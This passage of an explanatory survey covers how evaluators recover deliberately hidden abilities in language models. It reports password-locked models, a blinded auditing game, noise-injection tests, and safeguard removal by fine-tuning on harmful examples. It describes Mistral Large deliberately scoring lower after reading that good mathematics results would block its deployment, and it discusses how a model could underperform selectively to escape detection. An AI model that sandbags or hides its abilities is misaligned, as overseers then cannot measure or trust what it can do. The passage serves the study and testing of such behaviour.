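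The researchers removed safeguards in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by directional ablation. The main fine-tuning set had 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Two other sets had only safe replies, to imitate accidental removal of safeguards. The main case study covers Llama 3 chat models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ablation results cover only the four smaller models, because the team couldn't produce a good ablated version of the largest.

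The table gives the biology results before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The products and the gap are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
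| 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap roughly doubles between the smallest model and the largest. It dips at 70B because that model, from the later Llama 3.3 release, complied with 18% of the requests with its safeguards in place. The product after fine-tuning rises with each increase in model size.

Greater knowledge explains only part of this rise, because the smaller models still complied with fewer requests after the same treatment. If every model had complied with 80% of the requests, as the 405B model did, the product would have risen only from 0.46 to 0.68.

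In the Qwen 2.5 family, which the study also tested, the gap grew with model size for a different reason. The larger models had a bigger gap mainly because they refused more requests before fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, complied with 74% of the biology requests before fine-tuning and 51% after, while the 72B model went from 21% to 92%. Two families are too few to establish a general rule about size.

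### Willingness rose and accuracy did not

Fine-tuning on the harmful examples changed each Llama model's accuracy by at most two percentage points in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In biology, however, the 8B model's compliance rose from 0% to 73%, and to 98% with ablation.

Even before fine-tuning, the safety-trained models rarely refused WMDP's multiple-choice questions, because most of them are harmless in themselves. The toolkit also scores the most probable answer letter rather than the written reply, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. Similar scoring did miss much of the knowledge in the model that Łucki and colleagues had trained to refuse hazardous questions, but removing the Llama models' ordinary safety training barely changed their scores.

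How much refusals hide therefore depends on the test. With the Llama models, refusals appeared to hide almost nothing on WMDP and nearly everything on the open-ended requests, but the open-ended results didn't show whether the new answers were correct.

The product is a rough estimate of how likely a model is to give a correct answer to a dangerous request. The true figure is the probability that the model complies, multiplied by the probability that it is right when it complies. The study replaces the second factor with accuracy on different, mostly harmless, multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions. For example, if the fine-tuned 405B model were right in only 40% of its compliant answers, the true figure would be 0.32 instead of 0.68.

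The product also isn't corrected for guessing. A model that knew no biology but complied with every request could reach 0.46 by always choosing the longest option. The 1B model's accuracy of 57% is not far above that, so its gap of 0.32 may mostly show that it became willing to answer, with little dangerous knowledge behind the answers. The 405B model's 85% is much better evidence of knowledge, although a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model could guide someone through practical work.

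Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the 8B model's quality score for trivia answers from 93% to 70%, while its WMDP accuracy stayed at 73%. The largest model's quality score fell less, from 97% to 92%. Ablation changed the score by at most two points in the four Llama models. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of its examples, which may explain some of the loss. Lermen and colleagues found no damage in Llama 2, but both of their tests were multiple-choice, so they could have missed a similar decline in written answers.

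The extra compliance is even less likely to come from new knowledge when the model is fine-tuned on safe replies. Many of these replies were refusals, yet the 8B model complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests after training on 50 safe replies, and with 86% after training on 1,000. Its accuracy stayed within a point of the original model's.

### Abilities hidden without a refusal

If a model openly refuses a task, training it not to refuse can show whether it is able to do the task. The evaluator trains the model on a few examples that don't contain the tested knowledge, checks that this hasn't damaged its general abilities, and grades the new answers for correctness. If many are right, the refusals were hiding an ability. If most are wrong, the model was refusing a task it probably couldn't do well.

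Fine-tuning away refusals is a much weaker test when a model hides an ability without refusing, as a password-locked model can. Such a model already gives a compliant opening a high probability, so by the arithmetic above, training on examples of compliance barely changes the model. The examples also don't distinguish good solutions from poor ones.

A developer could build this kind of concealment into a safeguard. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes protecting open-weight models with deception, on the premise that a defence can still change the content of a model's answers when the model no longer refuses requests. A model protected this way could comply with every request and still not reveal its capabilities.

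Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the WMDP questions was about 73% before and after both treatments. This doesn't rule out that someone had trained the model to answer some of the questions badly without refusing them, because its accuracy could have stayed the same in that case too.

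## Can fine-tuning recover abilities that were deliberately locked?

If an evaluator fine-tunes a model and its score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. To find out how often fine-tuning fails, researchers try it on password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they already know. They fine-tune each model without using the password and compare its new score with the ceiling.

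### The idea and a first experiment

Roger (2023) proposed this method in *Password-locked models* while working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The post gives two reasons for building such models: to test how well evaluations work on a model that performs below its ability, and to learn how easily an organisation could hide what its models can do. It also suggests sometimes giving evaluation teams a locked model to see whether they estimate its abilities correctly.

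Roger predicted that prompting would badly underestimate a locked model's abilities, but that fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations would not. Roger also predicted that reinforcement learning would sometimes work, depending on whether the model ever produced a better answer that the reward could reinforce.

The post reports experiments only on reinforcement learning. Roger trained four small Pythia models (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters) to add lists of one-digit numbers step by step. The models always added lists of two to six numbers correctly. With seven to ten numbers, they gave the right sum only if the prompt contained the password, and otherwise left out every number after the sixth. Roger then trained the models with reinforcement learning on lists of all lengths, without the password. Accuracy without the password barely rose in any model.

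The two larger models also lost abilities they had before, so their results may reflect damage from training more than the strength of the lock. Roger thought longer or more expert training might solve this task, but was confident that someone could build a similar one on which it would fail. Writing positive product reviews was much easier. Models that had been trained only on reviews with three stars or fewer soon learned to write generic praise such as "excellent product", which earned the highest rating.

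### How the 2024 study locked its models

Greenblatt and colleagues, with Roger among them, turned the idea into a full study. They used two sources of answers to each problem x: a weak model W and a strong model S. The training set for the lock has two parts:

D = {(x, W(x))} ∪ {(password + x + password, S(x))}.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on each problem with and without the password, so that it imitated the strong model when the password was present and the weak model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn the correct sentence rather than react to any odd addition.

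The researchers first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. This matches the position of an evaluator who can get a model to try a task but only sees poor results. They tested four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Strong answers | Demonstrations for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | GPT-4's solutions |
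| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | The same model before locking | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same model, after supervised and reward-based training | Reference explanations by GPT-4 |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Correct answers |

The experiments used separate problems for locking, recovery and testing, so a model couldn't score well by remembering answers. On MATH, the locked model solved about 3% of the problems without the password and about 45% with it. On MMLU, it scored about 35% without the password, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

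The scores for explaining bugs are less exact than the others. An explanation counted as correct if a text-comparison model rated it close enough to GPT-4's explanation. The researchers set the threshold by labelling 50 examples by hand, and they describe the method as imperfect.

The researchers also checked on MATH whether simple prompting could unlock the ability without fine-tuning. Worked examples, two common jailbreaks and paraphrases of the password all failed to raise the score. Only prompts containing the password, or something very close to it, succeeded. The researchers had made no special effort to make the lock resist jailbreaks, so a more determined attempt might still have opened it.

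### One good answer can be enough

For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Krasheninnikov (2024), who co-authored the study, notes in the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight examples recovered most of the locked performance on MATH, while MMLU took a few hundred.

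Performance on code writing, MATH and MMLU eventually came close to the ceiling for each. The demonstrations came from GPT-4 or an answer key rather than the locked model's own strong answers, so the tester didn't need to know exactly how the model would have solved the problems.

A correct solution produces a much larger training error than an example of mere compliance does, because the locked model predicts a worse answer. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that recovering performance on MMLU took more examples because each one supplies only a letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise.

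A hypothetical calculation shows how much the length of the answer could matter. Suppose the locked model has a weak and a strong way of answering, and without the password the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the weak way. A correct solution is 100 tokens long. The strong way gives each token a probability of 0.8, and the weak way 0.6. The whole solution is then (0.8/0.6)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 trillion, times as likely under the strong way, so one example is enough to reverse the odds.

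Suppose the strong way gives the correct letter on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.6 and the weak way gives it 0.35. The letter is only 1.7 times as likely under the strong way, so reversing the same odds takes 13 questions. Fine-tuning would probably need more, because it learns much less efficiently than this calculation assumes.

The researchers trained on each small set many times over, repeating a single demonstration between 256 and 1,024 times. They chose the number of repetitions that gave the best average score on the test problems, which slightly inflates the results. An evaluator could choose the number using a separate set of graded problems instead. Each run on the tasks with written answers took only about one hour on one GPU.

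### When the demonstrations hold the model back

On the bug-explanation task, the locked model needed few demonstrations to improve, but with GPT-4's reference explanations it stayed well below its ceiling however many it received. It came very close to the ceiling when the researchers used the strong model's answers instead. They think the gap arose because reward-based training had made the strong model better than it could have become by imitating the reference explanations. An evaluator with only those explanations would have recovered part of the ability and had no sign that more remained.

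Demonstrations with many mistakes cause a similar problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older, weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their ceilings. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. The locked models may have outperformed Llama 7B because they couldn't fully reproduce its errors.

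Anthropic tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from that test. If the earlier model did the tasks badly, training on its answers could have left Claude 3 performing below its real ability.

Training on bad answers can also recover a locked ability slightly. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on a few answers from the same weak models they already imitated. Scores rose a little on two of the four tasks, though this training should have had no effect. In a separate post on this effect, Roger describes a model locked on MATH that improved after 200 training steps on two weak answers.

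These models had seen no demonstrations better than their locked behaviour, so training probably improved them by disturbing the lock. If so, part of the gain from good demonstrations could have the same cause. But this effect was much smaller than that gain, and it was strongest when training lasted four times as long as in the main experiments. On MMLU, the researchers largely removed the effect by locking the model with correct answers instead of another model's probabilities. The effect can therefore explain only a small part of the main results.

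### Training on one subject can unlock another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the subjects that matter. To test whether these are enough to recover locked abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues split MATH by topic and by difficulty, and MMLU into four broad subject groups. They then fine-tuned each locked model on 512 demonstrations from a single group.

On MATH, training on one group worked as well as training on a mixture of all the groups. On MMLU, the result depended on the subject. The researchers also locked one model on both coding and mathematics. In a talk on the study, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025) reports that mathematics demonstrations raised this model's mathematics score from about 5% to about 30%, and coding demonstrations raised it to nearly 28%. The coding demonstrations therefore produced roughly nine-tenths as much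 improvement as the mathematics demonstrations.

A single password might make this transfer too easy, because anything that weakens the model's reliance on it could unlock every subject at once. The researchers therefore trained other models with a different password for each subject, and taught them to answer weakly when given another subject's password. Fine-tuning on one subject still unlocked the others about as well, even with few demonstrations.

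Giving each difficulty level of MATH its own password also produced a weaker lock. The model still solved about 31% of the problems without any password, compared with 4% when all levels shared one, probably because it had trouble telling the levels apart. Since so little ability was hidden, a high score after fine-tuning is less informative. With separate passwords for algebra, geometry and number problems, the model solved only about 3% without a password, so the transfer between those topics is better evidence.

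The researchers suggest that a model represents "the correct answer" in general more strongly than "the correct answer in biology". Training it to give correct answers in one subject would then also affect its answers in others. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also left one subject out of the locking to see whether training on it would make the model easier to unlock. It didn't, because the lock had spread to that subject too. Without the password the model did badly there, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as unlocking a model locked on every subject. They conclude that training on subjects outside the locked set isn't very effective.

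In the 2025 talk, Roger also points out that the transfer depends on the model not knowing in advance which subject the evaluator will train on. A model that can tell the evaluator has good examples for coding but not for mathematics could code at full ability and underperform only in mathematics. Training on the coding examples would then correct nothing, because the model would already code that way. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the training subjects at random from all those in the evaluation.

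### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They gave the locked model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no examples to imitate.

One of the study's methods, *expert iteration*, works in rounds. The model answers 640 problems without the password, the algorithm keeps the 64 best answers and fine-tunes the model on them, and the improved model starts the next round. If several answers have the same score, the algorithm chooses among them at random. The study ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers.

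Another method uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In *iterated DPO*, the model answers each of 1,100 problems twice per round, for 12 rounds. The algorithm discards pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, because they contain no preference.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining bugs, as long as the locked model imitated a good enough weak model. The researchers used Pythia models with 7 billion, 1 billion and 400 million parameters as the weak models. On MATH, the methods worked fairly well when the locked model imitated the 7-billion-parameter Pythia, but worse with the 1-billion-parameter one, which the researchers say was so bad at mathematics that it "fails to explore good solutions". When the locked model instead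 produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, training with rewards couldn't recover the ability at all.

A reward can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Suppose, as an invented example, that a locked model gets one problem in 10,000 right. A round of expert iteration that samples 640 answers is then expected to produce 640 × 1/10,000 = 0.064 correct ones, and about 15 rounds in 16 will produce none. In those rounds, the algorithm still has to keep 64 answers, so it picks wrong ones at random and trains the model to repeat them.

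If the success rate never changed, the 50 rounds would produce about three correct answers in total, each probably in a training batch with 63 wrong ones. With a success rate of 10%, the first round alone would produce about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the batch, and the next round would start from a better model.

Iterated DPO has the same difficulty. A pair of answers is useful only if exactly one is right, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 1 in 5,000. On average, a round of 1,100 pairs would contain 0.22 useful pairs, and 12 rounds would contain about 2.6. With either method, the model might have a great deal of hidden ability that training never recovers.

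The locked MATH model did somewhat better than the one in this example. At its measured score of about 3%, it would answer roughly 19 of the 640 problems in a round correctly, though the rate may be lower when it samples its answers at random. So the lack of rewarded answers may not be the whole explanation. A weak model can sometimes reach a correct answer by guessing or faulty reasoning, and rewarding that answer strengthens the guess instead of the hidden ability. The study didn't check whether this happened.

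Fine-tuning a model on a few mediocre demonstrations can make later training with rewards more effective, even if the demonstrations are too weak to recover the ability by themselves. When the researchers fine-tuned a locked model on 16 answers from a somewhat better model before training it with rewards, it often reached a high score in fewer steps. The initial fine-tuning had to be brief, because stopping earlier than the test score indicated gave better results after the reward training.

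Giving partial credit also sped up learning a little, but it could reward wrong solutions. On the coding task, GPT-3.5 rated how correct each solution looked. The locked model's real performance eventually fell because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave high ratings to programs that didn't work.

Some failures may also come from the tester's lack of skill. Greenblatt and colleagues tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but struggled to get it to work. They note that recovering more complex abilities may require the expertise of large AI companies.

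These results support the 2023 prediction that reinforcement learning would be less reliable than training on good demonstrations. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found the same difference in a larger, strongly locked model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the model's abilities, but supervised fine-tuning recovered them fully.

### Models locked from the start

All the models above learned their abilities before a short period of fine-tuning added the lock. Earlier research suggests that such fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, so the lock might have been unusually easy to remove. An ability could be harder to recover if the model learned to hide it while acquiring it.

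Training a large language model from scratch was too expensive for the study, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with 18 million parameters on an artificial task. Each problem gave the model four digits and a sequence of functions to apply to them, chosen from 32 simple functions. The model had to apply every function correctly when given the password, and otherwise treat 16 of the 32 as if they did nothing.

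Some models learned to follow the password from the start of training, while others first learned to apply all the functions and acquired the lock afterwards. The models locked from the start needed 2 to 4 times as many demonstrations to recover to the same level.

Among the models locked later, those trained on more locking examples were also harder to unlock. Every model eventually unlocked, though, with fairly few demonstrations. This makes it less likely that the main results depend entirely on using locks made with only a little fine-tuning. But a toy model that composes functions is very different from a language model that has learned to hide something during months of training on text.

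### How far the results apply to other models

A password lock is a very simple rule for when to hide an ability. A model that hides an ability for another reason might rely on many features of its situation, and fine-tuning might have more trouble changing such a rule. Taylor and colleagues, who used locked models in a later blinded test, also warn that abilities may be easier to recover in these models than in models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

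The researchers also tried a less literal password. They trained one model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation, and another to do the reverse. A few demonstrations in the weak format restored good performance in that format, and reward-based training worked about as well as it had with an ordinary password. So the result doesn't depend on the trigger being a particular sentence. The rule was still simple, because the model only had to notice the language and notation.

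The hidden behaviour was also unusually prominent in these models, because half of the examples used for locking showed strong answers. The models were therefore still being trained on the ability that the locking was meant to hide, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring back behaviour trained so recently. In a more worrying case, a model might work out how to do something dangerous by combining other skills, without having seen an example of it. Evaluators wouldn't have a ready set of demonstrations for such an ability either.

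Roger proposes a test closer to that case. A model that is good at mathematics and at Welsh can probably do mathematics in Welsh, even if it has seen few examples of it. Researchers could train the model to do badly only at mathematics in Welsh and then try to recover the ability. The Spanish experiment comes close to this test, because the model with good English and weak Spanish never saw a good solution in the Spanish format while the researchers were locking it. But it had seen many good solutions in English, so the mathematics was still salient.

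Reward-based training is also easier because these models imitate a weaker one, so they still occasionally give a correct answer that can be rewarded. Niyigaba and colleagues lock a model by training it to give wrong answers without the password, which could leave fewer correct answers to reward. A model that deliberately avoided good answers during training could leave none to reward.

In a post accompanying the study, Roger and Greenblatt add that such a model might also influence what it learns from training. The results may therefore overstate how well training transfers between subjects, since nothing in the experiments tried to prevent that transfer. They suggest making the test harder by letting an opposing team periodically retrain the model to do well on recent training examples but generalise from them as badly as possible. They recommend such precautions for anyone who wants strong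 guarantees from reinforcement learning.

Despite these differences, they judged it likely, without measuring it, that 100 ideal demonstrations would recover 95% of the missing performance even in a model trying to hide it, at least for tasks as narrow as MATH and models similar to current ones. The study's conference slides describe the results as a moderate reason to doubt that models can hide abilities when evaluators have good demonstrations, and a weaker reason when evaluators can only grade answers.

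The models in the study had about 7 billion parameters. Roger said in 2025 that it would be shocking if supervised fine-tuning gave very different results on larger models, but was less sure about reinforcement learning. Larger models may need fewer rewarded answers to improve. They may also imitate a weak model more faithfully, which would leave fewer good answers to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to build a lock that resists fine-tuning. They mention that a developer determined to hide an ability could use "self-destructing" models, which other researchers designed to be hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has since applied a related kind of tamper-resistant training to models that hide their abilities.

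A dishonest company that controlled the fine-tuning test might not need such a model, because it could rig the test. For this reason, Roger and Greenblatt say the 2024 results are not very relevant to companies that hide their models' abilities.

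## Do later and blinded tests of locked models give the same answer?

When Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models in 2024, they knew that each one had a hidden ability, which tasks it covered and how well the model scored with the password. An outside evaluator knows none of this. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published a test closer to the evaluator's position. One team prepared five models, some locked, and another team had to work out which ones were locked.

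### Five models and a team that didn't know

Taylor and colleagues call the exercise an *auditing game*. The red team, three or four people, built the models and chose the evaluation tasks. On at least one task, a locked model had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it. A benign (unlocked) model could score at most five points below the model it came from. The blue team, also three or four people, received the models and their scores and estimated the probability that each was underperforming. To win, the blue team had to give every locked model at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, with evidence the referee found clear enough.

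Both locked models came from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find text hidden on a computer system. The three benign models had features that might arouse suspicion. For example, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was an 8-billion-parameter model padded with layers that did nothing, so it performed like a small model despite its apparent size.

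The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them. It received no feedback on its performance between the two phases. The table shows the probability of underperformance it gave each model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
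|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the team classified only Oak correctly, and even then it most strongly suspected a lock on a set of reasoning tasks where Oak had none. It was confident that Cedar, which was locked, was the only model fit to deploy. Much of the trouble came from prompting. The team expected that an unusual prompt might raise a locked model's score and do little for a benign model's, but several benign models gained at least as much as Cedar, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task.

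With training, the team got Cedar and Maple right and Oak wrong. Two out of five is no better than tossing a coin, though five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a success rate. The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded it for going above 90% or below 50%.

### One correct demonstration

The blue team's main training method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct solution to a problem from the evaluation, which Taylor and colleagues call *on-distribution training*. For each task, the team looked for a problem that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models reliably solved and the tested model reliably failed. It trained the tested model on Claude's solution many times, saved five versions along the way, and kept the one that scored best on the evaluation, which biases the results slightly upward.

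The table gives the two locked models' scores, in percent, on every task where the password made a difference of at least four points. "Original" is Llama 3.3 70B before it was locked. The last column gives the original model's score after the same training on one solution.

| Model and task | Locked | After training | With password | Original | Original after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
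| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75 | 92 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| Cedar, programming (BigCodeBench) | 44 | 53 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31 | 59 | 58 | 56 | 63 |
| Cedar, science (GPQA Diamond) | 37 | 54 | 45 | 49 | 55 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Oak, capture the flag | 28 | 64 | 41 | 56 | 63 |

In every row, the trained model scored higher than the locked model did with its password. This agrees with the 2024 result that one good demonstration can be enough on tasks with written answers, and extends it to models ten times as large and to tasks that involve many steps of tool use.

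Oak's score with its password is a poor upper limit for what training can recover. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, which gives a recovered share of more than 250%. Even with its password, Oak scored 15 points below the original model, so the training that created the lock seems to have damaged Oak's performance in a way the password didn't undo. The original model gained about 6 points from the same demonstration. The 13 points hidden behind the password, the 15 points of damage and the 6 points that any such model would gain add up to 34, which suggests where Oak's gain came from.

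A fairer ceiling is therefore the score the original model reaches after the same training. The locked models ended up between 4 points below and 3 points above that score, so nothing remained hidden as far as these tests can show. An evaluator with only the locked model couldn't make this comparison.

The Oak result came after the game. During the game, the blue team ran out of time to train any model on a capture-the-flag or tic-tac-toe demonstration, and never trained Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues think a gain as large as Oak's would have persuaded the team. If so, the team missed Oak because it hadn't run the test that would have exposed it.

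### Training on a different task

The team had no capture-the-flag demonstrations, so it tried training models on one task and testing them on another. This worked well for Cedar. After training on one solution to a science question, Cedar gained 17 points on capture the flag and 41 on tic-tac-toe, where it reached 100%. In a fuller comparison after the game, training on any of the tasks except tic-tac-toe improved Cedar on the others.

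Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but left its capture-the-flag score unchanged. During the game, the blue team tried versions of Oak trained on reasoning and programming and saw no improvement on capture the flag, so it lowered its probability that Oak was underperforming from 93% to 49%, even though Oak was in fact underperforming.

Roger's warning about selective underperformance, described above, predicts this difference. Cedar answered the science question badly, so training on a good answer corrected that behavior, and the correction carried over to other tasks under the same lock. Oak was already performing at its best in reasoning and programming, so training on good solutions to those tasks corrected nothing. The 2024 experiments on transfer mostly trained on subjects that the lock covered, which is the easier case.

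An evaluator who relies on transfer therefore has to assume that the model underperforms on at least some of the tasks used for training. This assumption is most doubtful for tasks that lack good demonstrations, which is where transfer would be most useful.

### Training models not to refuse

The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, using about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models' refusals fell almost to zero, but neither locked model improved on any task. On most tasks their scores fell considerably, especially on the two that required tools. Changing the training settings after the game made no real difference.

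The likely reason is that Cedar and Oak, like locked models in general, already complied with the questions, so they had little to learn from examples of compliance. The drop in scores also makes the test potentially misleading here, because damage from the training could have cancelled a small recovery.

To limit the damage, the team added ordinary conversations from the unaltered model to the training data. It stopped doing this when the addition raised the score of the *reference model*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that the team knew was benign, by 9%. Later, training with a different set of ordinary conversations gave about the same results as training without any.

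Other researchers had reported recovering locked abilities with anti-refusal training, but according to Taylor and colleagues, they often used training examples much closer to the evaluation questions. If those examples include good answers to similar questions, they partly show the model how to answer, and the recovery may have little to do with refusals.

### Why removal was easier than detection

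On-distribution training removed the underperformance of both locked models. It was also the blue team's best detection method, yet the team misjudged three models. Lack of time caused some of these errors, but the method also raised the scores of models that were not deliberately underperforming. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the team remained 90% confident that it was underperforming there. The reference model gained 10 points on reasoning.

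The results were worse on tic-tac-toe, where Baobab went from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%, larger gains than either locked model made on any task. The opponent always answers the same moves in the same way, so a model can win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

Outside tic-tac-toe, the gains from training separate locked models from benign ones quite well. Wherever the password raised the score by at least 10 points, training added at least 17, and no benign model gained more than 10. A threshold of 15 points would have sorted these cases correctly, but choosing it requires already knowing which models had a lock. That threshold would also have missed Cedar's weak lock on programming, where training added 9 points.

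Detection is even harder if locked models are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a lock, and that an evaluator flags every model that gains at least 10 points from one demonstration. If the test catches all 10 locked models and also flags a fifth of the 90 benign ones, it flags 28 models, of which 18 are benign. Accusing a developer of hiding an ability on this evidence would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

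An evaluator who wants only a reliable score doesn't have this problem, because they can train every model on every task and report the score after training. The training removes any lock, and it probably also corrects the performance of a model that was merely doing worse than it could, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which of the two happened. The next section discusses whether such a gain measures an ability the model already had.

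Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend on-distribution training for dangerous-capability evaluations in the short term, and say detection needs more research. Evaluators would still need to find out whether a model had been hiding an ability, because a model or developer that hides one thing may be hiding others.

Their recommendation requires a correct demonstration for each task, but it may be impossible to write one for an open-ended research problem. Training a reasoning model on another model's solution could also disrupt the way it reasons and lower its score.

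### Adding random noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. They add small random numbers to a model's weights and run the evaluation again. If the model was performing at its full ability, random changes should almost never raise its score much. If an ability was suppressed, the noise will sometimes disrupt the suppression before it destroys the ability, and the score will rise. A clear rise is a warning sign, and the better answers also show some of what the model can do.

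In the standard version of the test, they draw a random change for every weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps, since models became incoherent beyond that, and repeat the whole series with five sets of random numbers. The *improvement ratio* is

φ = m ÷ b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. A model that scores 40% without noise and at best 60% with it has a ratio of 1.5. The test takes about 500 runs of the evaluation, which is cheap for multiple-choice questions and expensive for tasks that take a model many steps.

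Because m is the best of so many results, φ will usually be a little above 1 even if noise never improves the model. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. The best of 100 independent runs would on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 62.5%, which gives a ratio of 1.25. The real inflation is smaller, because slightly altered copies of a model tend to get the same questions right. Models that weren't suppressing capabilities had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14 in these experiments.

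Models prompted to underperform had much higher ratios, mostly between 1.2 and 2.6. The largest, 10.3, belonged to Phi-3-medium on grade-school science questions. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.3 means that the model started below 10%, far worse than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Noise that merely made its answers random would therefore multiply its score several times without restoring any knowledge. The ratio would still show that the model had been avoiding the right answers, but the original score is enough to show that.

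The most interesting case is Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters and which nobody had told to underperform. While looking through files for an evaluation, it found a note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It then solved about 67% of 30 grade-school problems, and some of its written reasoning mentioned keeping its score down. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the note. This is very unlikely to be luck, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts. The chance of that happening at least once in 500 attempts is less than 0.3%.

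Tice and colleagues also tested two password-locked 7-billion-parameter models. Without the password, their ratios were 5.0 and 3.1, and with it they were about 1. The approach therefore looked promising for locks trained into the weights, but two models are a small sample.

### Noise on stronger locks

Later results are much weaker. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues applied a version of the noise test to Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. At these ratios, a model that starts at 50% would reach a best score of about 55% and 52%, respectively. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but individual ratios varied by around 0.1 in both groups, so a single ratio is weak evidence about any one model.

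Ratios near 2 were unlikely in this setting because the locked models still performed fairly well. Cedar scored 75% on the reasoning tasks while locked and 90% with its password, so full recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.2. On the four combinations of model and task where the password raised the score by at least 10 points, full recovery would have given ratios from 1.2 to 1.9. The average of 1.094 is well below that range, so noise usually recovered only a small part of the performance that the password restored.

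Noise also raised the models' scores when they had their passwords. Taylor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the improvement ratio and how far the model scored below the original Llama on the same task. The relationship looked much the same with and without the password. The improvement therefore seems to reflect underperformance of any kind, including accidental damage from training, so an evaluator can't use it to identify the cause.

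Le and colleagues found that adding noise didn't help on any of their eleven locked models, although fine-tuning worked well on them. Their measurements on one small model suggest a reason. They tracked how far the activations extended along a direction that separates locked from unlocked behaviour. The value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it had the password. As they raised the value, accuracy stayed low until about 31, 61% of the way between the two, and then rose sharply. To unlock the model, random noise would have to push the activations about 59 units in that direction and leave everything else mostly intact, which would rarely happen by chance.

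The same measurements show why directional ablation, which sets the value to zero, can fail to unlock a model. Zero is only 29% of the way from the locked value of −28 to the unlocked value of 68, so the model stays locked. In another model the unlocked value happened to be near zero, and ablation restored most of the hidden performance.

Adding noise to a model's weights is still worth trying when an evaluator has no demonstrations, which is when Tice and colleagues recommend it. They expect it to work less well on harder tasks, because noise may destroy a fragile ability before it disrupts the lock.

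### Retraining a few attention heads

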